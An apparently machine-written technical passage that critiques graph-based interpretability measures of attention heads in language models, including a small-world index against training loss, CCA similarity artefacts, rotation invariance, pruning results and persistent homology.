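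Huang and colleagues drew 400 questions from DRE-Bench, a test of abstract reasoning, with 200 from each of its two easier levels. As a model answered each question, they recorded every head's query vectors and averaged them over the answer, which gave each head one vector per question. To compare two heads, they kept the directions that explain 99% of each head's variance and applied canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the weighted sums of each head's entries that correlate most strongly with those of the other head. They transformed the correlations to emphasise high values, added them up to score each pair's similarity, and joined the most similar 25% of pairs.

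The small-world index (SWI) is the graph's clustering multiplied by its efficiency, each divided by its average in random graphs. Clustering measures how often a node's neighbours are connected to each other, and efficiency is the average of 1 divided by the shortest path length between two nodes. Each head has the same number of edges in the random graphs as in the original graph. An index of 1 therefore means that the graph has no more small-world structure than these edge counts alone would produce.

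| Model | Loss per answer token, level 2 | SWI, level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B, step 4,000 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Pythia 6.9B, step 71,000 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Pythia 6.9B, step 143,000 | 0.37 | 1.19 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.30 | 1.59 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.24 | 1.70 |

Across seven Pythia checkpoints, the index rose as the loss fell. Six finished models showed the same pattern, with identical rankings by index and by loss at both levels. However, ranking them by size gives the same order, apart from a tie at 8 billion parameters, so the index may just reflect size. Almost anything that grows steadily during training would also correlate with Pythia's loss. Huang and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.88 over three seeds for Pythia's level 2 indices, while the total rise was 0.73.

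### Does the similarity between heads depend on axes?

Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the queries, because the query weights are rotated to compensate. Rotating the queries within a head, with the keys rotated to match, doesn't change the CCA similarity, because the directions that explain 99% of the variance rotate with the data and CCA already searches over all linear combinations of them. So neither rotation changes the graph, whereas rotating the residual stream changes graphs of residual coordinates.

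The sum can still change when the model's output does not. Suppose a head's queries have a variance of 100 along one direction and 0.5 along another. The first direction explains 99.5% of the total variance, so the procedure drops the second. Dividing the queries by 10 along the first direction, and multiplying the keys by 10 along the same direction, preserves every attention weight. The variances are now 1 and 0.5, so the procedure keeps both directions and the sum gains a term. The 99% rule causes this problem, which CCA on its own doesn't have.

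Keeping more directions also inflates the measured similarity, because CCA finds high correlations by chance in small samples. With 200 questions and normally distributed queries, two unrelated heads that each keep 50 directions would have a typical canonical correlation of about 0.5, and the highest would be about 0.87. With 10 directions each, these figures would fall to about 0.22 and 0.44, and the summed similarity would be less than a tenth as large. Heads with varied queries keep more directions, so they would look similar to one another even if they had nothing in common.

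The random graphs correct for some of this. In an extreme case, half of the heads might keep many directions and all be joined to one another, which would join about 25% of all pairs. No other graph gives every head the same number of edges, so the index would be exactly 1. But the random graphs don't preserve which layers the edges connect. Heads in neighbouring layers read similar streams, so they may form clusters for the same reason that layered networks contain many diamonds. Shuffling edges only among pairs of heads from the same two layers would test this.

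Causal tests are straightforward when the nodes are heads, because a researcher can remove a head or some of its weights. In Llama 3.2 3B, 89% of the heads with the most influence on the loss had connections concentrated in few communities, compared with 37% of the rest. Huang and colleagues used this pattern to decide which weights to delete. After they removed 70% of Qwen3 4B's weights, perplexity was 40.3 with their method, 44.3 with the better of two competing methods, and 50.9 with uniform deletion.

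Breaking the method down by layers and heads gives less support to the roles of individual heads. For Qwen3 8B, uniform deletion gave a perplexity of 30. Using the graph only to divide deletions among heads gave a worse perplexity of about 40, using it only to divide them among layers gave about 30, and combining both gave 20. Repeating the combined test with shuffled head scores would show whether the graph's detail is responsible for that result.

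Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment*, also study attention heads but build a separate graph for each one, with token positions as nodes. They compared 62,480 such graphs from 151 models with seven human brain networks. Across 30 vision models, similarity to the brain networks did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the image benchmark ImageNet (r = 0.266, p = 0.156).

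Attention weights don't depend on the stream's axes, but the results of Chen and colleagues' method can. Models with rotary position encoding have no position vectors in the stream, so the team supplied artificial ones. If the model is rotated and these vectors stay fixed, the method could produce a different graph. The team also tried normally distributed random vectors, which favour no axes, and found consistent results. This is good evidence that the choice of axes made little difference in practice.

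### What distances between inputs leave out

Persistent homology can detect a hole among inputs, but it doesn't identify anything in the network that a researcher could remove. For example, if the activations for the seven days of the week form a loop, the layer arranges the days in a circle, but the model might not use that arrangement. To test whether it does, a researcher could find the plane in which the loop lies, remove the activations' components in that plane, and measure the effect on questions about dates. This test doesn't depend on the axes either, because the plane rotates with the stream.

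Measures that are unchanged by rotation also can't detect anything specific to the native axes, such as the small advantage that de Varda and colleagues found for residual coordinates. They miss more in hidden neurons. When Brown and colleagues applied random rotations just before the activation function, every distance between inputs stayed the same, and so did every component and hole, but the network's error rose.
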